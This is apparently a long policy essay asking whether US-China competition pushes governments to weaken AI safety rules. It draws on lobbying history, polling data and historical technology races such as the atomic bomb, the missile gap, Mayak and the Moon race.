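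In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Lawfare reported that supporters of the ban warned in ads that "we can't let China get the upper hand." In August, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million before the 2026 midterm elections to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Meta launched two of its own, which focus on state politics.

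By September 2026 some industry leaders had changed their minds. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety reasons. Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win, an argument some of these companies had helped popularize. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted even with Xi Jinping's.

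### What has to be true

In the first table of payoffs, a state dropped a useful safeguard if the value to it of the lead it could gain, *g*, was greater than the value of the safeguard, *v*. Suppose a rule delays a state by *n* months and each month of lead is worth *b*. Then *g* = *nb*, and the state should drop the rule only if *nb* is greater than *v*.

Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice: a lead lasts, rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing removes. The argument also depends on a rival that is pursuing the same goal with fewer restraints. If rules cause almost no delay, *n* is close to zero. If the rival has a different goal, or if a lead soon disappears or brings no security, *b* is small. But *n* and *b* are multiplied, so someone who thinks the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the world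 can reasonably object to a delay of one week. Many arguments about how much a country loses by adopting a rule are therefore arguments about *b*.

### Whether China is in the same race

The supposed prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or the superintelligence that might follow it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. His 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and Heeks also found critics who think that talk of an AI cold war exaggerates China's capabilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

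Chinese policy offers some support for this. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to explore, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for a single large effort. These points come from a Transformer article based on joint work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not an independent check on his view. However, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were running several AI races.

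Spending is harder to interpret. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Per company, the American firms' annual figure is about nine times Alibaba's. China's lower spending could mean that it is not trying to reach AGI first, or that it is trying but cannot get the chips or the capital.

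People who think China is racing stress the second possibility. At a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the Republican congressman John Moolenaar asked why else China would be "so desperate" for American-designed chips. In 2018, Xi called on China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon, but adds that Beijing does not intend to slow down.

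American claims that China is secretly racing to build AGI have a poor record. In 2017 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare." Beijing probably wants to lead in AI without seeing AGI as the goal. This could change, particularly if Chinese leaders come to believe that Washington is seeking permanent dominance.

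China does restrain its technology companies, despite claims to the contrary. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once told an interviewer, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 essay that quotes him, notes that China's 2021 crackdown on these companies cost them about $1 trillion in market value. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, under rules that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls "quite heavy-handed."

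However, Beijing had softened the rules before issuing them, dropping a general licensing requirement that had been in the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage. Much of the assessment also concerns political content, so an American company could fairly reply that its Chinese competitors do not face the particular safety tests proposed for it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, says Beijing has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their burdens, and doubts that China competes under equal rules.

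### How long a lead lasts

Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computing, published models and researchers who change jobs. Some of the narrowing on MMLU may be an illusion, though, because the gap has to shrink as both countries' models approach full marks.

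More recent accounts still put American models ahead. In 2026 Brookings described a clear American lead on many tests, including mathematics, coding and long tasks for AI agents, and in September Rapley judged Chinese models to be catching up but still behind. Brookings explains that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese developers short of computing power, so the lead may last as long as the shortage matters. Abiri doubts that the shortage will matter for long, because in January 2025 DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model using export-restricted chips.

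America's continuing lead does not quite fit Abiri's conclusion. Each American advance soon spreads, but American companies have stayed ahead by producing new ones. Even a lead of a few months, renewed in this way, can be useful, for example by giving companies time to fix weak points in their software before hostile states have an equally good tool for finding them.

The main disagreement is whether a lead in AI could ever be decisive. Under President Biden, some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain permanent dominance, because AI that improves AI would make a small lead grow. If they were right, we can infer little about the future from how rivals caught up in 2024. The technology executive Alvin Graylin questions this belief in the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and the legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that AI competition has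 no finish line and that racing ahead often helps competitors, who copy the results. Nobody can yet test the officials' belief directly.

Abiri's evidence that leads are short makes a lead look less valuable, but it also makes a given delay look more serious. If the United States were only three months ahead, for example, a rule that set it back three months would use up the whole lead.

### How much rules slow development

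China's rules caused one of the few regulatory delays that have been measured. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed their assessment. Approvals then sped up. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 services. China narrowed the gap with the United States over the same period, so the rules cannot have crippled its AI industry, though it might have narrowed the gap faster without them.

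For other evidence that regulation need not slow innovation, Abiri turns mostly to other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision. This scheme cut the time to authorise them by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
- In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months under later rules.
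- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%.

These cases show that governments can regulate faster, but they don't show that rules place no burden on companies. The British firms may have attracted more money because the regulator accepted promising ones. Drug reviews became quicker partly because companies began paying fees for them. A review of 9.9 months would still be a long wait in AI, where Abiri himself says leads disappear within months. The IBM figure comes from a company that sells software for governing AI. Abiri also accepts that a badly designed rule can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

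The safety rules that campaigners actually propose for frontier models seem likely to slow America much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that meant a 2% delay, a year's work would take about a week longer. This is one blogger's rough calculation, but opponents of the rules have seldom offered a better one. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) lists overregulation among America's main obstacles in the competition, but its complaint covers much more than AI safety.

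What a rule delays also matters. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Thirty days would be a third of a three-month lead, but the wait would delay customers' access and revenue more than research, because a company can keep working on its next model while officials examine the last one. A limit on training itself would slow research directly.

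### Whether haste makes a country safer

Even a lasting lead might do a country more harm than good if it skips precautions to get it. Abiri considers three periods, taken from the 2023 Senate testimony of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He worries about cyberattacks and propaganda in the near term, AI help with biological weapons later, and systems that nobody can control in the long term. He thinks deregulation makes each danger worse, partly because dangerous capabilities spread. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, and a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology the same year.

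The spread of capabilities is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If a Chinese developer releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards three months later, an American rule may delay the danger by only three months. His argument is stronger for accidents, which can happen to the country that builds a system whatever its rival does, and for theft. A duty to protect frontier models from hackers would make the United States safer and help it keep its lead, so even someone determined to beat China has a reason to support it.

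Amodei's own 2023 testimony gives the opposing view. He warned that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values." That is an argument against stopping alone, and it has less force against testing a model before release. Supporters of the Regulation Sacrifice often treat being ahead and being unregulated as the same thing, although a government could also protect its lead by restricting chip sales. (Whether an American lead is good for the world is a separate moral question.)

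### Whether talk of a race changes public opinion

Americans want the United States to lead in AI, but they also want AI rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* is based on a representative sample of 2,000 people. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters chose stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. An earlier survey of 2,299 voters by the same polling company had a similar result. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), majorities of both parties among 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, though the institute campaigns on AI safety and may have chosen favourable wording.

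*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared seven countries and found the strongest support for regulating AI in China, Britain and the United States, so the Chinese public is not obviously more relaxed about AI than people elsewhere.

None of these polls measures the effect of mentioning China. Measuring that requires randomly assigning people to hear the argument or not. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in 2018 with 2,000 American adults, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, in which an official urged the United States to stay ahead, Elon Musk warned that a race could lead to catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to common humanity.

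The call to stay ahead did little to change people's views. Zhang and Dafoe estimate that Musk's warning reduced agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%. Hawking's warning had no clear effect. People also saw little conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China, as their answers to the two questions had a correlation of only −0.05.

This is weak evidence about AI rules. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military investment and cooperation, not domestic regulation. The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment could not show the effect of the idea of a race by itself. In a much smaller pilot, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, participants who read about an AI-driven conflict gave a mutual pause by the United States and China a 19% chance, compared with 13% among those who did not. But the pilot had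 only 42 participants and asked for forecasts rather than preferences.

A better experiment would ask one group whether it supports a particular AI rule and ask another the same question after a sentence about China. If support is about 60%, each group would need roughly 1,500 people to have a good chance of detecting a five-point change. For now, the polls suggest that the China argument does not overturn public support for regulation. If it affects policy, it probably does so by persuading politicians.

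### An excuse or a cause

Companies usually dislike rules that cost them money, and many American politicians dislike regulation. Perhaps both would have opposed AI rules anyway, and China only gives them a patriotic reason. In that case the United States would have had weak rules even without a rival, so by the baseline test there is no race to the bottom.

The lobbying history supports this objection. The companies cited China against competition law, privacy law and copyright as well as safety tests, which suggests that they already disliked the rules and then used China as an argument against them. They kept doing so while China was tightening its own rules. In January 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that Biden had burdened American companies with his AI order without considering whether China would do the same. China had by then had binding rules on generative AI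 for well over a year. Responsible Statecraft noted that opponents of SB 1047 also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments.

But a lobbyist's excuse can still change a politician's mind. The investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers in Washington who favoured AI regulation until he brought up China, and then wanted American companies to win. He has an interest in seeming persuasive, but experienced lobbyists keep using the argument, presumably because they think it works. If it decides even a few close votes, rivalry has lowered standards, whatever the lobbyists' motives.

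Trump's argument about China in September 2026 is harder to explain as just an excuse to please AI companies, because the leaders of three of the largest wanted to slow down. However, he and his allies also dismissed those leaders' worries as overblown or self-serving, so he might have refused a slowdown even without the rivalry with China. Other parts of the industry, including chipmakers and investors, still had much to lose from a slowdown. Trump's June order on testing also shows that rivalry does not rule out every safeguard.

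Support for selling chips to China is evidence that a person doesn't sincerely fear losing the AI race, but it is not decisive. Someone who thinks that losing would be a disaster should hesitate to sell China the equipment for the race. Yet the Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell China some chips in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Sacks argued that if Chinese AI ran on American chips, China would have less reason to develop its own chips. So the policy could reflect a different idea of winning and not only a wish for sales.

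Researchers could get better evidence from voting records, which would show whether politicians who cite China also oppose rules in industries where China is no threat. If they do, rivalry probably explains little of their opposition to AI rules. Researchers could also send legislators' offices a briefing on an AI bill, randomly choose which copies include a paragraph about China, and compare the replies. If a court case made internal company emails public, they might show whether executives feared Chinese competitors or only thought that senators did.

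Congress could also test whether opponents of an AI rule object to the rule itself or only fear falling behind China. It could propose a version that would take effect only after inspectors confirmed that China had adopted the same rule. Opponents who fear only falling behind should be able to accept that version, while those who object to the rule itself would still vote against it. Some sincere opponents would also vote against it because they don't trust Beijing to let inspectors see everything, so Congress would need to consider opponents' reasons as well as their votes.

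## What earlier technology races did to safety

Historians can now read many of the once-secret memos and intelligence estimates behind the technology races of the twentieth century, so they can compare what officials believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. That comparison is still very hard to make with AI. Officials often misjudged the other side badly, and some kept taking the same risks after learning the truth. But rivalry does not explain every accident, and even bitter rivals sometimes agreed on a safeguard.

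### The German bomb

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Nazi Germany. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) found that American scientists' fears peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones would be ready. He had seen no intelligence about German work but assumed, reasonably, that the Germans knew as much as he did. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

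The Germans did know about as much, but they drew the opposite conclusion. That same month, their experts estimated that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The Allies found this out slowly:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
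- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German weapon was unlikely. He refused to treat this as final while any report pointed the other way.
- In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search of captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring.

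Work on the American bomb continued throughout. Groves's caution was defensible. If he thought that facing a German bomb without an American one would be a hundred times as bad as continuing for nothing, he should have stopped only if the chance of a German bomb was below 1%. But intelligence can rarely prove that a secret programme does not exist, so this reasoning can justify almost anything. The same problem arises with the claim that losing a race to superhuman AI would be catastrophic.

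The project had also acquired other purposes. Arjun Makhijani points out that its planners had discussed bombing the Japanese fleet, but seem to have considered using the bomb against Germany only vaguely. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left that December, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* that most of the colleagues who shared his worries stayed because they were curious about the science. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He wrote this some forty years later, so he may have misremembered the conversations.

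### Precautions in Chicago and New Mexico

In 1942, Compton planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest about 25 miles from Chicago. Construction workers there went on strike in October, and the site would not have been ready until the end of the year. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested building the reactor on the university campus instead. His team assembled it in a squash court, without radiation shielding or a cooling system, according to the National Park Service. UChicago News' *First nuclear reactor, explained* adds that nobody told the mayor.

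The reactor worked safely on 2 December, so the move probably saved them several weeks. Officials were more careful with the next reactor and moved it to a safer site in rural Tennessee. Engineers still designed and built it in nine months, according to ORNL, the national laboratory that developed there.

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, did more harm. Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Planners chose the date because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed the result, although forecasters expected better weather on 18 and 19 July. Doctors had warned of radioactive dust. But the National Security Archive (2024) shows from declassified documents that General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, cared most about secrecy and also wanted to avoid lawsuits. He accepted a monitoring system and an evacuation plan. The threshold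 for evacuation was a total dose of 60 to 100 roentgen, hundreds of times the daily limit of 0.1. Officials had also prepared a press release blaming the blast on exploding gas shells.

They never used it, yet heavy fallout reached several ranch families whom Army surveyors had missed. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that the fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945.

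The US Department of Energy's official history *Safety and the Trinity Test* quotes the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, who recommended after the test that any future site have nobody living within 150 miles. His advice gives a rough baseline for what a careful government would have done. The nearest home to Trinity was about 20 miles away. Germany had already surrendered, so fear of it cannot explain the date of the test, though the war with Japan and the coming contest with Moscow may. In 1951, with the Cold War under way, the United States opened a test site about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

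### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A secret American estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that officials sidelined their objections and kept the true numbers secret for years.

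The Bulletin argues that the rush to build missiles hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. That made everyone less safe, but the harm came from the arms race itself rather than from dropping a safeguard. The Soviet Union was developing these missiles anyway, so American restraint might have delayed the danger without preventing it.

The US Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it began keeping some in the air at all times, armed with hydrogen bombs. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. Conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland, causing similar contamination, and the Air Force ended the flights. By then, the missile gap,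 a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, had been known to be false for more than six years. Belief in the gap was probably not the only reason for the flights, since they did protect some bombers from a surprise attack.

Competition in weapons also helped make such flights unnecessary. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) pointed out that hydrogen bomb technology made medium-sized warheads smaller, lighter and cheaper. Engineers could then fit them to missiles better able to survive an attack, and a country with such missiles has less need to keep bombers in the air.

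### Mayak and Castle Bravo

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to end the American monopoly. The Mayak plant in the Ural Mountains made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and from 1949 it dumped highly radioactive waste in the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water. Later it stored such waste in cooled tanks. One tank's cooling system failed, the waste inside dried out, and on 29 September 1957 it exploded. Fallout reached an area where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities moved roughly 10,000 of them, many of them months later, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

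The race with the United States explains the dumping of waste at Mayak better than the 1957 explosion there. Soviet managers were desperate for plutonium in 1949, but by 1957 the country had possessed the bomb for eight years and had time to install better instruments on its waste tanks. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also leaked waste and released radioactive iodine, but had no comparable explosion. Secrecy and the lack of any independent inspector probably mattered at least as much as the race did. Less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. Its operators had been hurrying to make material for a British hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on testing, and one of Britain's main aims was to win nuclear cooperation from its ally, the United States.

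The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some hydrogen fuel in August 1953, and American officials were anxious to have a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. They tested a design for one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout burned people on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles away, and many of them later developed thyroid disease. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the 23 crew died that September.

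A slower programme might have made the same mistake about lithium. The United States had moved the people of Rongelap before its much smaller tests in 1946, but in 1954 it left them where they were. Commanders went ahead even though forecasters had reported worsening winds during the night. Fear of Soviet progress may explain why they did not want to wait, but not why the islanders had not been evacuated beforehand. An evacuation would have taken very little time, and officials seem to have thought the islanders' safety was not worth the trouble.

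### Two fatal spacecraft

The United States and the Soviet Union both raced to the Moon, although the Soviet government denied for decades that it had taken part. In 1961 President Kennedy promised a landing before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure and had left a lot of flammable material inside. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the pressure. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

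In April 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire, the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 with one cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov. All three earlier attempts to fly the spacecraft without a crew had gone seriously wrong, and one had ended in an explosion on the launch pad. But no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, and the United States had completed ten crewed flights in that time. A solar panel failed to open in orbit, and Komarov died when his parachutes failed. Rivalry is a convincing explanation for the decision to launch, because the Soviet programme skipped the normal, well-known precaution of first flying a spacecraft successfully without a crew.

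The race to the Moon is a weaker explanation for the Apollo 1 fire, because NASA had already used pure oxygen in its spacecraft for years to make them lighter and simpler. In 1986, seven astronauts died on the shuttle Challenger after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. The race to the Moon was over by then, so schedule pressure can be deadly even without a foreign competitor.

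Secrecy may also have led to deaths. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet government hid this until 1986. If NASA had known, it might have paid more attention to the danger. But American researchers had already had their own oxygen fires, so the information alone might not have been enough.

After the Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 accidents in 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union each stopped crewed flights for about a year and a half. NASA fitted a hatch that opened quickly, removed flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. It still reached the Moon in July 1969, ahead of the Soviet Union and within Kennedy's deadline. NASA therefore didn't lose the race by pausing for safety, but it already had a better rocket programme than its rival and had time to spare.

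### Biological weapons after the ban

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought such weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. In terms of the earlier payoff example, the lead was worth less than the safeguard, so the United States could give up biological weapons whatever its rival did. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

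The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in 1973. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. By one insider's account, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift did not know. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted a military cause in 1992.

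Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their disused sites in 1991. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that the United States had helped create this belief by feeding Moscow false reports through double agents. If both are right, the world lost a safeguard partly because the Soviets wrongly believed the Americans had abandoned it.

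Better information might not have stopped the Soviet programme. Some Soviet commanders may have wanted these weapons because the Americans had none, and thousands of scientists depended on the programme for their jobs. Much of the Soviet military archive on the subject is still closed. Inspections would at least have made the programme harder to hide.

### A treaty and a lock

The best counterexample from the Cold War is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Several things made it possible. Fallout had become a worldwide scandal after the Castle Bravo test, and parents had learned that radioactive strontium was collecting in children's teeth, so each government wanted less fallout at home whatever its rival did. Each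 could also detect large explosions in the air from outside the other's borders. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere.

The negotiators also asked for little. A complete ban failed because underground explosions can look like earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Moscow would accept two or three a year, and Washington wanted at least seven. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all underground. The arms race did not slow, though one safeguard became much stricter. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and China tested bombs in the air until 1980.

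Sometimes a state gains when its rival becomes safer. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from exploding without the right code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. Sharing it served American interests because a Soviet officer who fired a weapon without permission could have started a war that destroyed American cities, and the locks would not help the Soviet Union win a war. The Soviet Union did develop its own controls, though it is unclear how much the American example contributed.

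Even this safeguard was harder to enforce than to announce. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Such cooperation is also politically fragile. American and Chinese laboratories exchanged methods of protecting nuclear material from 1994 until 1999, when American accusations of Chinese spying ended the programme.

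### Gene editing and drug trials

Biotechnology offers another comparison, though its outcome is not yet known. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel, then at the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that AI will make it much easier to understand and alter human genes. He expects a race to the bottom in ethical standards if the United States and China have nearly equal capabilities and do not coordinate. Since he sees little chance of coordination, he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

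Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* gives examples of China's willingness to experiment. In 2019 a Chinese laboratory put a human gene linked to brain development into eleven monkeys, six of which died. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first praised this as a milestone. China imprisoned him only after an international outcry.

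But Chinese law on this subject has become stricter as the rivalry has grown. China made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos, which BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* interprets as a response to the scandal. Wei (2024), in *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*, reported an ethics guideline that rules out all clinical research on changes that children could inherit. The US Congress has repeatedly renewed a 2015 budget rule that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering such trials. Two weeks after He's announcement, the heads of the Chinese and American science academies jointly called for better international oversight, according to *Draw clearer red lines around human gene editing* (2018). Nie and Pickering (2018), in *He Jiankui’s Genetic Misadventure, Part 2*, questioned the habit of treating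 China as the West's opposite in bioethics. Drexel could fairly answer that a written ban does not guarantee enforcement.

Standards look more vulnerable in ordinary drug trials, where more money is at stake. The US health department's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) sets out plans to simplify early trials. It notes that China overtook the United States in its share of first-stage human trials in 2021, and that global companies spent over $137 billion in 2025 on licences for drugs and other assets based in China. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Karim Mikhail, an FDA official, complained that early trials can take two years in the United States and nine months in China.

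The department says it will not compromise safety, and some of its plans support this. The FDA's formal review takes 30 days, much as in China and Australia. Contract negotiations and ethics approval can add up to 13 months, and agreeing on contracts sooner doesn't reduce anyone's protection. Other changes deserve more scrutiny. The FDA wants companies to submit less data before a first human trial, which it thinks could save them 6 to 12 months. In some cases it will accept toxicity tests in one animal species instead of the usual two. Dropping tests does not lower a useful standard if those tests rarely predicted harm to people. The FDA also plans to let outside institutions both help companies prepare their applications and help review them, which could weaken the review. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported in August that the agency expected to choose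 these institutions by the end of the year.

China is speeding up approvals too. Its new rules on biomedical technologies took effect in May 2026 and, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *China’s New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game*, ban some research and set a limit of 20 working days for approvals. The American plan also cites Australia, an ally, as a competitor. This looks more like New York losing companies to New Jersey than like a contest for power, although Congress's National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology presents Chinese dominance in the field as a security threat. So far, both countries have hurried the trials that attract investment but kept their bans on gene-edited babies, which would bring little money or power soon.

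### Why famous races mislead

People tend to remember technology races that nearly ended in disaster. If 5 of 20 races caused a serious accident, and people remember all 5 but only 3 of the other 15, then 5 of the 8 races they remember (63%) caused one, compared with 25% of all the races. In 1959, for example, Soviet scientists tested the American Albert Sabin's polio vaccine on more than 10 million people, and the United States later adopted it. Few people list this among the events of the Cold War, because nothing went wrong.

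Two other biases work in the opposite direction. Governments hid accidents such as Mayak for decades and may have hidden others successfully. And if the Cuban missile crisis had led to nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often races cause disasters. They are better evidence of how a race can lead officials to drop a precaution, as when the Soviet Union put Komarov in an unproven spacecraft.

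Past technology races also need to be compared with similar work done without a rival. The Challenger disaster, which happened in such work, suggests that people who study only famous races will blame rivalry for some accidents that bad management would have caused anyway.

### What carries over to AI

Of the problems in earlier technology races, misjudging a rival's progress applies most clearly to AI. Software is harder to count than missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country could fake advances in AI and lead others to chase abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev made similar false claims about Soviet missiles. Public testing of released AI models should correct some errors, but outsiders can't test a model that a company or an army keeps to itself.

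The momentum of large projects probably carries over to AI as well. The atomic bomb project and the bomber flights both outlived the beliefs that had helped to justify them. AI companies have investors, employees and data centres that depend on continued growth, so proof that China was not racing might not slow them much.

AI development differs from nuclear testing in who controls it. Governments controlled every nuclear test in 1963, so three signatures on the Partial Test Ban Treaty were enough to bind the three countries that had done most of the testing. Private companies lead AI development in the United States and China, and they compete with others at home as well as abroad. A deal between the two governments would therefore have to come with domestic rules that companies obeyed. However, courts can make a company pay for harm much more easily than they could have made Mayak, the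 Soviet state's plutonium plant, pay.

AI models can also be copied much faster than nuclear weapons. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years after the Trinity test to test its own atomic bomb, because it had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's files can start using it the same day if they have enough chips. Theft therefore shortens leads and spreads dangerous models, but methods for making models safer can spread just as quickly if their owners publish them.

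Finally, AI has paying customers. Banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere cost businesses almost nothing because the tests had no customers, but banning a type of AI model could take away a product that millions of people use. Customers can also expose faults. Boeing hurried its 737 MAX airliner to market to match a new Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within five months of the first crash and did not let it fly again until Boeing had fixed the design. By contrast, people living near Mayak waited more than thirty years for their government to admit what had happened. But this kind of correction works only when the failure is visible and some of the harm can still be prevented, so it would not help with an AI accident that nobody could stop.

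## What the United States, China and Europe have done with their AI rules

The US federal government weakened its AI rules in 2025 and began to tighten them again in 2026. China kept adding rules but put off a general AI law. The European Union passed the strictest law of the three and then postponed a large part of it. This record, from 2023 to December 2026, does not look like a full race to the bottom, in which the United States and China would both be dropping safeguards on civilian AI, one soon after the other, mainly in the areas where they compete.

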